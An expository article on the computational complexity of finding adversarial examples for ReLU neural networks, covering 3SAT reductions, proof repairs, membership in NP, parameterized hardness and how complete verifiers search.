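# NP-hardness of finding adversarial examples for ReLU networks, and defences built on it

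## The attack problem and the argument from hardness to security

An adversarial example is an input that differs only slightly from an ordinary one but that a machine-learning classifier assigns to a different class. In image recognition, the difference can be too small for a person to see. Finding such an input is NP-hard for neural networks built from the ReLU function, one of the most widely used kinds. No known algorithm solves every instance of this problem in reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. In practice, though, simple gradient-based attacks easily find adversarial examples for ordinary trained networks. Some defences nevertheless try to use the hardness of the problem against the attacker. Whether they can succeed depends on exactly which problem is hard and who has to solve it.

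### Networks, balls and adversarial examples

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each node takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a fixed non-linear function. In a ReLU network that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which presents an early solver for proving properties of such networks, writes the values in layer i as Vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ Vᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ), where Wᵢ is a matrix of weights and Bᵢ a vector of biases. A ReLU is active when its input is positive, and returns that input unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and returns 0.

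An input's activation pattern records which ReLUs are active on that input. Inputs with the same pattern form a region with flat sides, and on that region the network is a linear function plus a constant. A classifier has one output per class and picks the class with the largest output. We write f(x) for the class it picks for input x.

Defining "slightly different" requires a measure of distance, and two are standard. The L∞ distance between two inputs is the largest change in any one coordinate. The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance. The ball of radius ε around x contains every input within distance ε of x. For an image, the L∞ ball is a box, so every pixel may change, but none by more than ε. The L2 ball allows a large change to one pixel if the others hardly change.

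The remaining definitions follow *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023). An adversarial example for x is an input x′ in the ball of radius ε around x with f(x′) ≠ f(x). The decision boundary distance of x is the smallest distance from x to any input in another class. The classifier is locally robust at x if the ball contains no adversarial example. These definitions compare the network's output on x′ with its output on x, not with the true label. They also simplify human perception, a simplification Marro and Lombardi accept as adequate when ε is small enough.

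### The attack as a search and as a question

An attacker who wants the least visible change has an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖ subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The minimum value is the decision boundary distance. Complexity theory mostly deals in yes/no questions, so it uses a second form:

is there an x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x)?

The two forms are nearly interchangeable. Anyone who knows the minimum distance can answer the yes/no question by comparing it with ε. Conversely, each yes/no answer can halve the interval that contains the minimum, so twenty answers shrink the interval about a millionfold.

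The answer "no" means that every x′ in the ball has f(x′) = f(x), which is the definition of local robustness. Deciding robustness is therefore the complement of the attack problem, with the same instances but the "yes" and "no" answers swapped. One adversarial example proves a "yes" to the attack problem, and anyone can check it by running the network once, whereas a proof of "no" has to cover every point in the ball.

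An exact attack finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, or finds the nearest one. A complete verifier returns either an adversarial example or a proof of robustness. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), a complete verifier needs a search that takes exponential time in the worst case, while an incomplete verifier runs in polynomial time but isn't guaranteed to return an answer. Any adversarial example that a heuristic attack finds is real, but the attack can miss one that exists, so its failure doesn't prove robustness.

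The standard heuristic is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of both attack and training. It needs a loss, a number that grows as the network moves away from the right class. For the L∞ ball it goes like this:

1. Start at x, or at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which each coordinate raises the loss.
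3. Move every coordinate by a small step α in its own direction, up or down.
4. Project back onto the ball, by clipping any coordinate that has moved more than ε from its original value.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the class changes or the budget runs out, then perhaps restart from another random point.

The update is xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ))), where Π is the projection. Each step takes about as much computation as a training step on one example.

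### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two ReLUs:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁).

The network's score is s = h₁ + 2h₂, and it outputs "red" when s is at least 4 and "blue" otherwise. The input under attack is x = (1, 0), which gives h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, so s = 1 and the output is "blue".

Two ReLUs allow four activation patterns. Within each, the score is linear, so finding the nearest red point means minimising a distance subject to s ≥ 4 and the sign conditions that define the pattern, all of which are linear constraints. For the L∞ distance this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with many variables.

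| h₁, h₂ | Region | Score | Nearest red point, L∞ | Nearest red point, L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active, inactive | x₁ + x₂ > 0, x₂ ≤ x₁ | x₁ + x₂ | (2.5, 1.5), distance 1.5 | (2.5, 1.5), distance 2.12 |
| active, active | x₁ + x₂ > 0, x₂ > x₁ | 3x₂ − x₁ | (−0.25, 1.25), distance 1.25 | (0.5, 1.5), distance 1.58 |
| inactive, active | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, x₂ > x₁ | 2x₂ − 2x₁ | (−1, 1), distance 2 | (−1, 1), distance 2.24 |
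| inactive, inactive | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ x₁ | 0 | none | none |

With both ReLUs active, the formula 3x₂ − x₁ equals −1 at (1, 0), so it has to rise by 5. If each coordinate can move by at most t, the formula can rise by at most 3t + t = 4t, so t must be at least 1.25, which gives the point (−0.25, 1.25). Both sign conditions hold there, so the point is valid. With only h₂ active, the same calculation gives (−0.5, 1.5) at distance 1.5, but x₁ + x₂ is positive there, so the point lies outside the region where the formula applies. The nearest red point that satisfies that region's sign conditions is the corner (−1, 1), at distance 2.

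The decision boundary distance at (1, 0) is 1.25, the smallest L∞ distance in the table. The nearest adversarial example under L∞ is (−0.25, 1.25), and the classifier is locally robust at (1, 0) for every ε below 1.25. Under L2, the nearest adversarial example is (0.5, 1.5).

On the same network, PGD with s as the loss and an L∞ ball of radius ε = 1.3 misses an existing adversarial example when it starts at (1, 0). The gradient there is (1, 1), so both coordinates rise together. The path stays in the first region and ends at the corner of the box, (2.3, 1.3), where s = 3.6 and the answer is still blue. Random starts can find an adversarial example because small steps from any point with x₂ > x₁ lead to (−0.3, 1.3), where s = 4.2 and the answer is red. Such points make up about 19% of the box, so the probability that twenty random starts all miss is about 1.5%. With ε = 1.5, random starts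 are unnecessary because the path from (1, 0) reaches (2.5, 1.5), which is red.

The table gives an exact attack, but it can be very long. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ activation patterns. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks on which Katz and colleagues tested their solver had 300 ReLUs each, so the table for one of them could have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows. They still proved several properties of these networks because many of the ReLUs did not matter for the property in question, but this shortcut is not available in the worst case.

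### P, NP, coNP and Σ₂ᵖ

Complexity theory sorts yes/no problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with the size of the instance. An instance of the attack question consists of a network, an input and a radius ε, and its size n is the number of bits needed to write all three down. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps does not run in polynomial time, because 2ⁿ eventually exceeds every fixed power of n.

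P is the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve. NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have short evidence that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. The attack question belongs to NP because the adversarial example is itself the evidence. When inputs may be arbitrary real numbers, writing one down exactly could be awkward, but an activation pattern can serve as the evidence instead, and the checker solves the linear program for that pattern. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) traces this kind of evidence to a 1985 theorem in logic. In the small example, the activation pattern is one row of the table.

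coNP is the mirror image, the class of problems whose no-answers have short evidence. Local robustness belongs here, since an adversarial example refutes it. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) identifies this "for every input" question as the one that complete verifiers answer.

Theorists use reductions to compare how hard two problems are. Problem A reduces to problem B if a polynomial-time procedure turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A fast algorithm for B then yields a fast algorithm for A, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would yield one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP.

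Almost nobody expects P = NP, but nobody has ruled it out. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that complexity theorists had regarded as a warm-up for it since the late 1970s. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reported that no mathematician had yet fully checked Anthropic's proof by hand, and that Varun Kanade of Oxford expected P versus NP to need new methods.

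The complexity class Σ₂ᵖ also matters for defences. The attack question has the form "is there an x such that ...", but training a robust network leads to a longer form: are there weights θ such that, for all x′ in the ball, the network with weights θ gives x′ the same class as x? Proposing weights does not settle this question, because checking them means proving robustness, which is itself a coNP problem. Σ₂ᵖ is the class of problems of this longer form. It contains NP, and most theorists believe it is strictly harder, so that even a machine that answered NP questions instantly could not solve every problem in Σ₂ᵖ in polynomial time. Marro and Lombardi proved that the training question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete even for a single input. They also proposed Counter-Attack, a defence that attacks each incoming input and refuses to classify it if the attack succeeds, in the hope of leaving the attacker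 with the harder problem.

### From hardness to security

Cryptography is the model for using hardness as protection. An attacker with unlimited computing power could try every key and so break any cipher that protects long messages with a short key. Such ciphers are safe only because real attackers cannot do that much computation. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) asked whether a classifier could be safe in the same way, with adversarial examples that exist but that no polynomial-time attacker could find. The argument needs five premises when applied to ReLU networks.

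1. Finding an adversarial example for a ReLU network is NP-hard.
2. So, if P differs from NP, no efficient attack works on every network.
3. The deployed network is one on which attacks fail.
4. The attacker cannot manage with a worse perturbation.
5. The defender can afford its own part of the work.

Therefore the classifier is safe from attackers with limited computing power.

Premise 1 is a theorem. Katz and colleagues proved that checking linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and Marro and Lombardi showed the same for the special case of adversarial attacks, first for L∞ and then for other norms, including L2.

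Premise 2 follows from premise 1 by the definition of NP-hardness, so it is also a theorem, though a conditional one. "Efficient" means polynomial time, and "works" means that the attack always finds an adversarial example when one exists. P ≠ NP concerns only deterministic algorithms. To cover randomised attacks, such as PGD with random restarts, the premise needs the slightly stronger assumption that NP is not contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. This assumption is also standard, and Soltanalian (2026) uses it in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*.

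Premise 3 is a large assumption. The first two premises imply that every efficient attack fails on some network, possibly a different one for each attack, but the conclusion requires one particular network on which they all fail. Marro and Lombardi write that they chose the networks in their proofs without considering how likely these are to arise in practice. Soltanalian proved that exact verification stays hard in the worst case even after small random noise perturbs every weight, but did not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Garg and colleagues proved something like premise 3, but for a purpose-built task in which each input carries a digital signature that the attacker would have to forge. They also showed that any such gap between computationally bounded and unbounded attackers requires average-case hardness, meaning hardness on instances drawn at random from some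 distribution, not only the worst ones. They left open whether image classification allows such a gap.

Premise 4 is an assumption about what the attacker wants. The hard problem is to find an adversarial example within an ε fixed in advance, or to find the nearest one, but an attacker may accept one that is farther away. In the small network, the naive path reached an adversarial example without any search, using a perturbation 20% larger than the minimum. If a change of that size still goes unnoticed, the difficulty of finding the smallest one does not prevent the attack.

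Premise 5 concerns the defender's computing resources, and whether it is true depends on the defence. A defender who wants training to guarantee robustness faces the Σ₂ᵖ problem. One who runs Counter-Attack with an exact attack must solve an NP-hard problem for every input, including the harmless ones.

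## How a ReLU network can encode a satisfiability problem

Finding adversarial examples for ReLU networks is NP-hard because a small ReLU network can check a logical formula. A simple procedure turns any formula into a classifier and an input such that an adversarial example exists near that input exactly when the formula has a solution. An exact attack that always ran in polynomial time would therefore solve logical problems for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm.

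3SAT is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. The formula joins clauses with "and", and each clause joins three literals with "or". A literal is a variable or its negation, such as *a* or "not *a*". An assignment of truth values satisfies the formula if every clause contains at least one true literal. 3SAT is NP-complete, so a reduction from 3SAT to the attack problem proves that the attack problem is NP-hard.

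### A network that counts satisfied clauses

The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, but it also accepts every number in between. An encoding that works on true/false inputs can therefore fail on other inputs. For example, we could give the literal *a* the value z and the literal "not *a*" the value 1 − z, add up the three literals of each clause, and cap each sum at 1. If every input is ½, every literal is also ½, so each clause adds up to 1.5 and is capped at 1, the value for a satisfied clause, whatever the formula.

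Wurm gives a network that avoids this. For a variable with input z, it computes one value for the variable and one for its negation:

pos(z) = 2·ReLU(z − ½) − 2·ReLU(z − 1)

neg(z) = 2·ReLU(½ − z) − 2·ReLU(−z)

pos(z) is 0 up to z = ½, rises in a straight line to 1 at z = 1, and stays there. neg(z) is its mirror image, so it is 1 up to z = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at z = ½, and stays there. The two are never both above 0, and at z = ½ both are 0. At z = 0.75, pos(z) is ½ and neg(z) is 0, so *a* is half true and "not *a*" is entirely false.

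For each clause, the network adds the values of the literals to get a sum s, then computes ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), which caps s at 1 so that a clause with two or three true literals counts only once. The output M(z) is the total of these capped sums over all clauses.

For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the network uses four ReLUs per variable, two per clause and one for the output, or 4n + 2m + 1 in all. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses gives a network with 1,201 ReLUs in three layers. Writing down the network takes time proportional to the length of the formula.

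Three facts about M carry the proof.

1. If every input is 0 or 1, M is the number of clauses that the assignment satisfies. Each literal then has value 1 or 0, so a clause contributes 1 if it has a true literal and 0 if it has none.
2. For any real input z, M(z) is at most the number of clauses that the rounded input satisfies, where rounding sends every coordinate above ½ to 1 and every other coordinate to 0.
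3. At the centre (½, ..., ½), M is 0, because every literal there has value 0.

The second fact did not hold for the naive network. The proof starts with a clause that the rounded input fails to satisfy, so all its literals are false after rounding. If one of them is *a*, then *a* rounded to 0, so z ≤ ½ and pos(z) = 0. If one is "not *a*", then *a* rounded to 1, so z > ½ and neg(z) = 0. All three literals are therefore worth 0 before rounding too, and the clause contributes nothing. Each remaining clause contributes at most 1, so an input between true and false never scores higher than the assignment it rounds to.

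### From the count to an adversarial example

We turn the count into a classifier by comparing it with a second output that always equals m − ½, as Wurm does in a proof about backdoors. The classifier outputs class 1 when M is at least m − ½ and class 0 otherwise. The attack instance consists of this classifier, the centre x = (½, ..., ½) and the radius ε = ½ in the L∞ distance. The ball is the cube of all inputs with coordinates between 0 and 1, and its corners are the 2ⁿ possible assignments. By the third fact, the classifier puts the centre in class 0, so an adversarial example is any point of the cube in class 1.

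If the formula has a satisfying assignment, the corresponding corner lies in the ball. M equals m at that corner, so it is in class 1 and is an adversarial example.

Conversely, suppose the ball contains an adversarial example z. Then M(z) is at least m − ½. By the second fact, rounding z gives an assignment that satisfies at least m − ½ clauses. The number of satisfied clauses is an integer, so this assignment satisfies all m, and the formula is satisfiable.

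The formula therefore has a solution exactly when the input has an adversarial example within ½, which completes the reduction.

The bound on M holds for all real inputs, not only those in the cube. If the formula is unsatisfiable, M never exceeds m − 1 and the classifier outputs class 0 everywhere. We can therefore enlarge the ball without creating false solutions, which extends the proof to other distances. Under L2, the corners are at distance √n/2 from the centre, so a ball of radius ½ misses them when there are two or more variables. A radius of n/2 is large enough to include them, and the rest of the argument stays the same.

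A network is locally robust at an input exactly when no adversarial example exists within the given radius, so deciding local robustness is coNP-hard. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) had already used a 3SAT reduction with the same centre and radius to help prove that several robustness notions are coNP-complete for ReLU networks.

### Two small formulas

An example with two variables and two literals per clause is small enough to check by hand. Formulas with two literals per clause are themselves easy, because a polynomial-time algorithm solves all of them, so the example shows how the construction works and not why it is hard. Take the formula

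(*a* or *b*) and (not *a* or *b*) and (*a* or not *b*).

Its only solution makes both variables true. With m = 3, the threshold for class 1 is 2.5.

| Input (*a*, *b*) | *a* or *b* | not *a* or *b* | *a* or not *b* | M | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (0.75, 0.75) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
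| (0.875, 0.875) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The nearest adversarial example to the centre is (0.875, 0.875), so the decision boundary distance is 0.375. An adversarial example must round to (1, 1), so both coordinates exceed 0.5 and the two negated literals are 0. If neither coordinate has moved by more than t, then *a* and *b* are each at most 2t. The first clause contributes at most 1 and the other two at most 2t each, so M is at most 1 + 4t. M must reach 2.5, so t must be at least 0.375.

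Adding a fourth clause, (not *a* or not *b*), rules out the only solution and raises the threshold to 3.5. Each of the four corners satisfies exactly three clauses, so M is at most 3 everywhere. The centre is therefore locally robust at every radius, whereas with three clauses the decision boundary was 0.375 away.

PGD also fails on this network when it uses M as its loss. Moving a coordinate farther from ½ can only raise the value of the literal that is true on that side, while the opposite literal stays at 0. The gradient therefore pushes each coordinate away from ½ or not at all, so no coordinate ever crosses ½. A run that starts at (0.8, 0.3) can only move toward (1, 0), where M is only 2.

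With the three-clause formula, a random start in the cube therefore succeeds with probability ¼, the chance that both coordinates start above ½. In general, each restart succeeds exactly when its starting point rounds to a satisfying assignment, so PGD amounts to guessing assignments at random. For a formula with 100 variables and a single solution, each restart succeeds with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A better attack on this network might read the clauses off the weights and pass them to a satisfiability solver, but if P differs from NP, no solver is fast on every formula.

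### Why the problem is in NP

To be NP-complete, the attack problem must also belong to NP. An adversarial example can serve as evidence for a "yes" only if its length is polynomial in the size of the instance, because the checker has to read it. Over the real numbers, an example can have infinitely many digits. Even if we allow only fractions, we would still have to rule out a network whose adversarial examples all need exponentially many digits.

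Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, avoided the gap by using the activation pattern as evidence. A pattern takes one bit per ReLU, so it is always short. It also removes the non-linearity. For a ReLU with input u and output y, the checker replaces the equation y = ReLU(u) as follows:

- if the pattern marks the ReLU as active, by u ≥ 0 and y = u;
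- if the pattern marks it as inactive, by u ≤ 0 and y = 0.

The remaining constraints are linear equations and inequalities. For the attack problem, the L∞ ball adds the linear constraints −ε ≤ x′ᵢ − xᵢ ≤ ε, one pair for each coordinate. The evidence also includes a class j other than f(x), and the checker adds the linear condition that output j must exceed the output for f(x). If a tie would not change the class, the checker maximises output j minus the output for f(x) and tests whether the maximum is positive. These are linear programs, which can be solved in polynomial time.

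The check is correct in both directions. Any solution of the linear program is a real adversarial example, because its values satisfy every ReLU equation. Conversely, if an adversarial example exists, running the network on it gives a pattern whose linear program has a solution.

In the three-clause example, the network has 15 ReLUs, so the evidence is 15 bits long. Let p and q be the inputs of *a* and *b*. On the activation pattern of (0.875, 0.875), the first clause contributes 1, the second 2q − 1 and the third 2p − 1, so the network reduces to M = 2p + 2q − 1. The checker only has to find p and q between ½ and 1 with p + q at least 1.75.

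The linear program can also be used to show that the input itself would have been good enough evidence. The journal version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), uses the standard result that if a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one that takes only polynomially many bits to write down. So whenever the attack problem has a solution, it has one that is short enough to guess directly, though the proof of this still uses the activation pattern to set up the linear program.

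For the L2 ball, the checker can minimise the squared distance to x under the same linear conditions, a convex quadratic program that can also be solved in polynomial time.

The argument depends on the weights being known constants. Wurm points out that the unknowns are then only added together and multiplied by constants. If the weights are also unknown, they are multiplied by other unknown values, so the conditions are no longer linear. Wurm proves that verification with uncertain weights is complete for ∃ℝ, a class whose central problem is deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This holds even for networks without ReLUs, for which the usual verification questions are in P.

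### The first proof and its repair

Katz and colleagues published the first version of this theorem in 2017, in an appendix to their paper on the Reluplex solver. Their problem was to decide whether any input to a network satisfies a given list of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs, which is more general than finding an attack. They also reduced 3SAT to their problem, and the idea of building clauses out of ReLUs comes from their proof. However, Sälzer and Lange found flaws in both halves of the proof.

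The membership half took an input as evidence and did not bound its length. This is the gap described above.

The hardness half had trouble with inputs between true and false. Katz and colleagues gave "not *a*" the value 1 − x and computed each clause as 1 − max(0, 1 − s), where s is the sum of its literals. To force every input x close to 0 or 1, they added a gadget that computes

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε)

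for a very small ε (here a precision constant, not the radius of a ball), and they required the result to lie between 0 and ε. They claimed that this holds only if x is within ε of 0 or 1. As Sälzer and Lange showed, it holds for every x between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.1 and x = 0.2, for instance, both terms are 0, which is within the permitted range. The gadget therefore excludes nothing, and setting every input to ½ passes all the tests for any 3SAT formula. The printed construction would declare every formula satisfiable.

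Sälzer and Lange replaced the gadget with

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½.

For each variable x, the network computes |x − ½| − ½, which is 0 exactly when x is 0 or 1. Requiring this value to be 0 for every variable leaves only true/false inputs, and requiring the clause values to add up to m, the number of clauses, leaves only satisfying assignments. Some nodes in this construction don't apply a ReLU. To cover pure ReLU networks, Sälzer and Lange replaced each such node with two ReLU nodes, using the identity u = ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u). They also proved that the problem remains NP-hard with a single hidden layer.

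Katz and colleagues later published an extended version, *Reluplex: a calculus for reasoning about deep neural networks*. According to Sälzer and Lange, it repairs the proof of NP-hardness in a slightly different way but leaves the proof of membership in NP unchanged. The theorem was never in serious doubt, as Sälzer and Lange said when they pointed out the flaws. A different early proof, by Ruan and colleagues, had a similar problem. It used the sign function and treated every negative number as "false", but adding the same number to two "false" values can give results with different signs. For example, −3 and −1 are both negative, but 2 − 3 is negative and 2 − 1 is positive.

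### Norm balls and fixed-precision inputs

An NP-hardness proof for general linear constraints doesn't immediately apply to attacks. An L∞ attack is a special case of the general problem, so it is also in NP, but a special case can be easier. The repaired proof constrains many outputs at once, with one equation per variable, whereas an attacker only needs to change the class. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) came closer to attacks by showing that it is NP-hard to find the perturbation within a box that most increases a network's loss. It credited the result essentially to Katz and colleagues.

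Marro and Lombardi stated the theorem for attacks on classifiers. By their Theorem 3.1, the attack question is NP-complete for the L∞ ball. Corollaries extend this result to other Lᵖ distances, to targeted attacks (where the attacker wants one particular wrong class), and to every classifier that runs in polynomial time.

The inputs have fixed precision, meaning that every input fits in the same number of bits and any two different inputs are at least some distance μ > 0 apart. Digital images and tensors of 32-bit numbers meet both conditions. This makes it easy to show that the problem is in NP, because an adversarial example takes no more bits than x and can itself serve as the certificate.

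The minimum spacing also makes the hardness half simpler, because a ReLU network can then compute exact yes/no tests. One of the gadgets is

step₀(x) = (ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − μ)) / μ.

The step function is 0 when x is at most 0, and 1 when x is at least μ. It rises with slope 1/μ in between, but no permitted input falls there. If the inputs are multiples of 1/256, μ is 1/256 and the slope is 256. Applying the step function to x − ½ tests whether a coordinate x is above ½, which Marro and Lombardi treat as "true". They use these tests to build "and", "or" and "not", which they combine to encode the whole formula.

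The instance again has its centre at (½, ..., ½) and radius ½. In this encoding the centre represents "all variables false", which might satisfy the formula, so the network includes a separate test for the centre and puts it in class 0. For L2 and the other distances, Marro and Lombardi keep the radius at ½ and choose a point nearer to the centre than the corner is. This works because any permitted move above ½ counts as fully true.

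The proof makes a small error in defining its "or" gadget as or(x, y) = step₁(x + y). Since step₁ is 1 whenever its argument is at least 0, or(0, 0) comes out as 1 instead of 0. Using x + y − 1 as the argument gives the right value in all four cases, and the rest of the proof still holds.

The classifiers in this proof are very unlike trained ones. Their outputs depend on the input only through steep steps at ½, so unless some coordinate lies within μ of ½, the gradient is exactly zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Wurm's network shows that hardness doesn't require such steps or the extreme weights that produce them, because its literal values rise gradually with slope 2 and the weights between its nodes are all 1 or 2 in size. Following its gradients leads to the best point among those that round to the same assignment as the starting point, but the gradients don't indicate which of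 the 2ⁿ assignments to start from.

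## What an exact attack costs and what makes it cheaper

An exact attack that checks every activation pattern of a network with k ReLUs solves up to 2ᵏ linear programs. If k is bounded, so is 2ᵏ, and the attack runs in polynomial time. Twenty ReLUs give about a million linear programs, which is feasible, but every further ReLU doubles the number. On larger networks, an exact attack has to skip most patterns. It can skip a pattern if no input produces it, or if a quick calculation shows that none of the inputs that produce it are adversarial.

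### Counting the linear pieces

Each ReLU in the first hidden layer switches between active and inactive along a hyperplane in the d-dimensional input space, which is a line when d = 2. In that case, 100 ReLUs cut the plane into at most 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 pieces, so at most 5,051 of the 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of active and inactive ReLUs occur. Within each piece, the inputs to the second hidden layer are linear functions of the network's input plus constants. A second layer of 100 ReLUs therefore cuts each piece along at most another 100 lines, which gives at most 5,051², or about 25.5 million, pieces in all.

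*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) gives the general bound for a network with d inputs, ℓ layers (ℓ − 1 hidden layers and an output layer) and at most n ReLUs per hidden layer. Such a network has on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear pieces. Listing the pieces and solving a linear program on each takes about that many steps, times a polynomial in the network's size.

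The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues tested have five inputs and six layers of 50 ReLUs. Fifty hyperplanes cut five-dimensional space into at most 2.4 million pieces, so six layers give at most about 1.8 × 10³⁸ pieces. That is far fewer than the 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible on/off patterns of the ReLUs, but still too many to check one by one. The bound doesn't help for images, because even a small image has 784 pixels, and 100 hyperplanes in 784 dimensions can produce all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns.

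### Shallow, low-dimensional and narrow networks

The bound depends on depth, input dimension and width, so restricting one of them might make exact attacks fast. Restricting depth alone is not enough, because Sälzer and Lange's hardness result holds even for a single hidden layer if the number of inputs can grow.

For a network with a fixed number of inputs d and one hidden layer of n neurons, enumeration takes about nᵈ steps, which is polynomial in n. But the exponent grows with d, and for n = 1,000 and d = 10 there are already 10³⁰ steps. An algorithm that took f(d) · Nᶜ steps would be more useful, where N is the size of the instance, f is any function and the exponent c doesn't depend on d. Problems with such an algorithm are called fixed-parameter tractable in d, and they include some questions about ReLU networks. For example, with one hidden layer, an algorithm can decide whether two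 different inputs ever give the same output in (d+1)ᵈ steps times a polynomial in n. For d = 10, the first factor is about 2.6 × 10¹⁰, however wide the network is.

Froese and colleagues showed that no such algorithm is likely for verification. They proved that deciding whether a network with one output is ever positive is W[ℓ−1]-hard in d for every ℓ ≥ 2. The classes W[1], W[2] and so on contain problems that most theorists believe are not fixed-parameter tractable. They are defined using Boolean circuits, and the t in W[t] is the maximum number of gates with three or more inputs on any path from input to output. The problem is therefore hard for higher levels of the hierarchy when the network is deeper.

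The proof by Froese and colleagues starts from the problem of deciding whether a graph whose vertices have k colours contains k vertices, one of each colour, that are all joined to one another. They encode this problem in a network whose input dimension is proportional to k. The 3SAT reductions could not give this result because they use one input per variable, so the dimension grows with the formula.

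The same reduction gives a lower bound on running time under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which assumes that 3SAT with v variables takes at least cᵛ steps in the worst case, for some constant c above 1. If the hypothesis holds, for any fixed depth the exponent of n must grow at least in proportion to d, so enumeration is essentially optimal.

The one-hidden-layer result holds even for networks without biases, and a scaling argument extends it to attacks, which search only a ball around an input. Without biases, halving the input halves the output. The output at the origin is therefore 0, and if it is positive anywhere, it is also positive arbitrarily close to the origin. If a classifier returns class 1 when the output is positive and class 0 otherwise, then for every ε above 0, the origin has an adversarial example within ε exactly when the output is positive somewhere.

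Narrow networks can also be hard to verify, even with a single input. With d = 1 and n = 4, the enumeration bound is about 4^(ℓ−1), which is exponential in the depth. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) proved that verification is NP-complete for networks with four ReLUs per layer and one input between 0 and 1. With one ReLU per layer, the network's output either only rises or only falls and has polynomially many pieces, so verification takes polynomial time. The complexity for widths 2 and 3 is an open question.

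Their reduction encodes a whole assignment as one base-4 number, with the digit 1 for true and 3 for false, so (true, false, true) becomes 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64 = 0.453125. A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it could not extract ordinary binary digits, the first of which jumps from 0 to 1 at ½. Using only the digits 1 and 3 leaves gaps between the encoded numbers where the output can change gradually.

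Most numbers between 0 and 1 encode no assignment, and the reduction must prevent them from counting as solutions. The value ½ caused the same difficulty in Katz and colleagues' first proof. Bournez and colleagues solve it by repeating a small subnetwork of width 2 once per variable. The result outputs 0 only for inputs very close to one of the 2ⁿ valid codes, where n is the number of variables. *Iterated Narrow Networks* reaches the same width-4 result by simulating a Turing machine, and concludes that the computation needed for certification grows with depth and not with width.

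### How a complete verifier searches

Complete verifiers save time by ruling out many activation patterns at once. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, describe a family of such methods. They start from an encoding by Tjeng and Tedrake that expresses each ReLU through linear constraints and one yes/no variable. Suppose that a ReLU has input z and output h, and that z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u everywhere in the ball. The encoding adds a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

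- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u · δ
- h ≤ z − l · (1 − δ)

If δ = 0, the constraints force h = 0 and z ≤ 0, so the ReLU is inactive. If δ = 1, they force h = z and z ≥ 0, so it is active. With every ReLU in this form, the attack becomes a mixed-integer linear program, for which good general solvers exist.

The bounds l and u on each ReLU's input come from interval arithmetic, which starts with the range of each network input in the ball and computes the bounds layer by layer. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is always active in the ball, and if u is at most 0, it is always inactive. In either case the ReLU is called stable, and only unstable ReLUs, those with l < 0 < u, need a δ.

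Interval arithmetic can give ranges that are much too wide, because it treats dependent quantities as independent. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* gives an example with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1. The sum of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic returns −4 to 4. To keep track of such dependencies, modern verifiers carry linear functions of the original input through the layers.

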